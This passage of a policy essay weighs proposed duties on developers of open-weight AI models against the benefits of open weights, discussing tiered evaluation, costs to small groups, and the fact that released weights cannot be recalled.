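All of these duties put some benefits of open models at risk. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and check a developer's claims. Defenders can use open models to look for security flaws without depending on a few companies. Open weights also made much of the research on cheap reasoning training possible. Yue and colleagues, for example, could study what reinforcement learning adds to a model because they were free to train public models.

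A university group could not afford a worst-case test on OpenAI's scale, and few start-ups have experts who can judge dangerous biology. If the law held original developers responsible for everything that others did with their models, many would probably stop releasing weights, which would benefit large companies with closed models the most.

Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models more capable than the best closed ones, but only simple checks for models well below the frontier. This seems a sensible way to limit the burden, and it would require little for most of the small models used in cheap runs. It would fail only if cheap training could make such a model capable enough to be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly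 motivated attackers. Such attackers would presumably start from the strongest model they could get.

No new duty can recall weights that are already public. As long as copies of today's Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models exist, people will be able to train them with whatever teacher models and methods appear later. Holding back a new model that is only slightly better would therefore prevent little harm, unless it were one of many small steps towards a dangerous level of capability. The case for a strict test is strongest when a release would be clearly more capable than anything people can already download.
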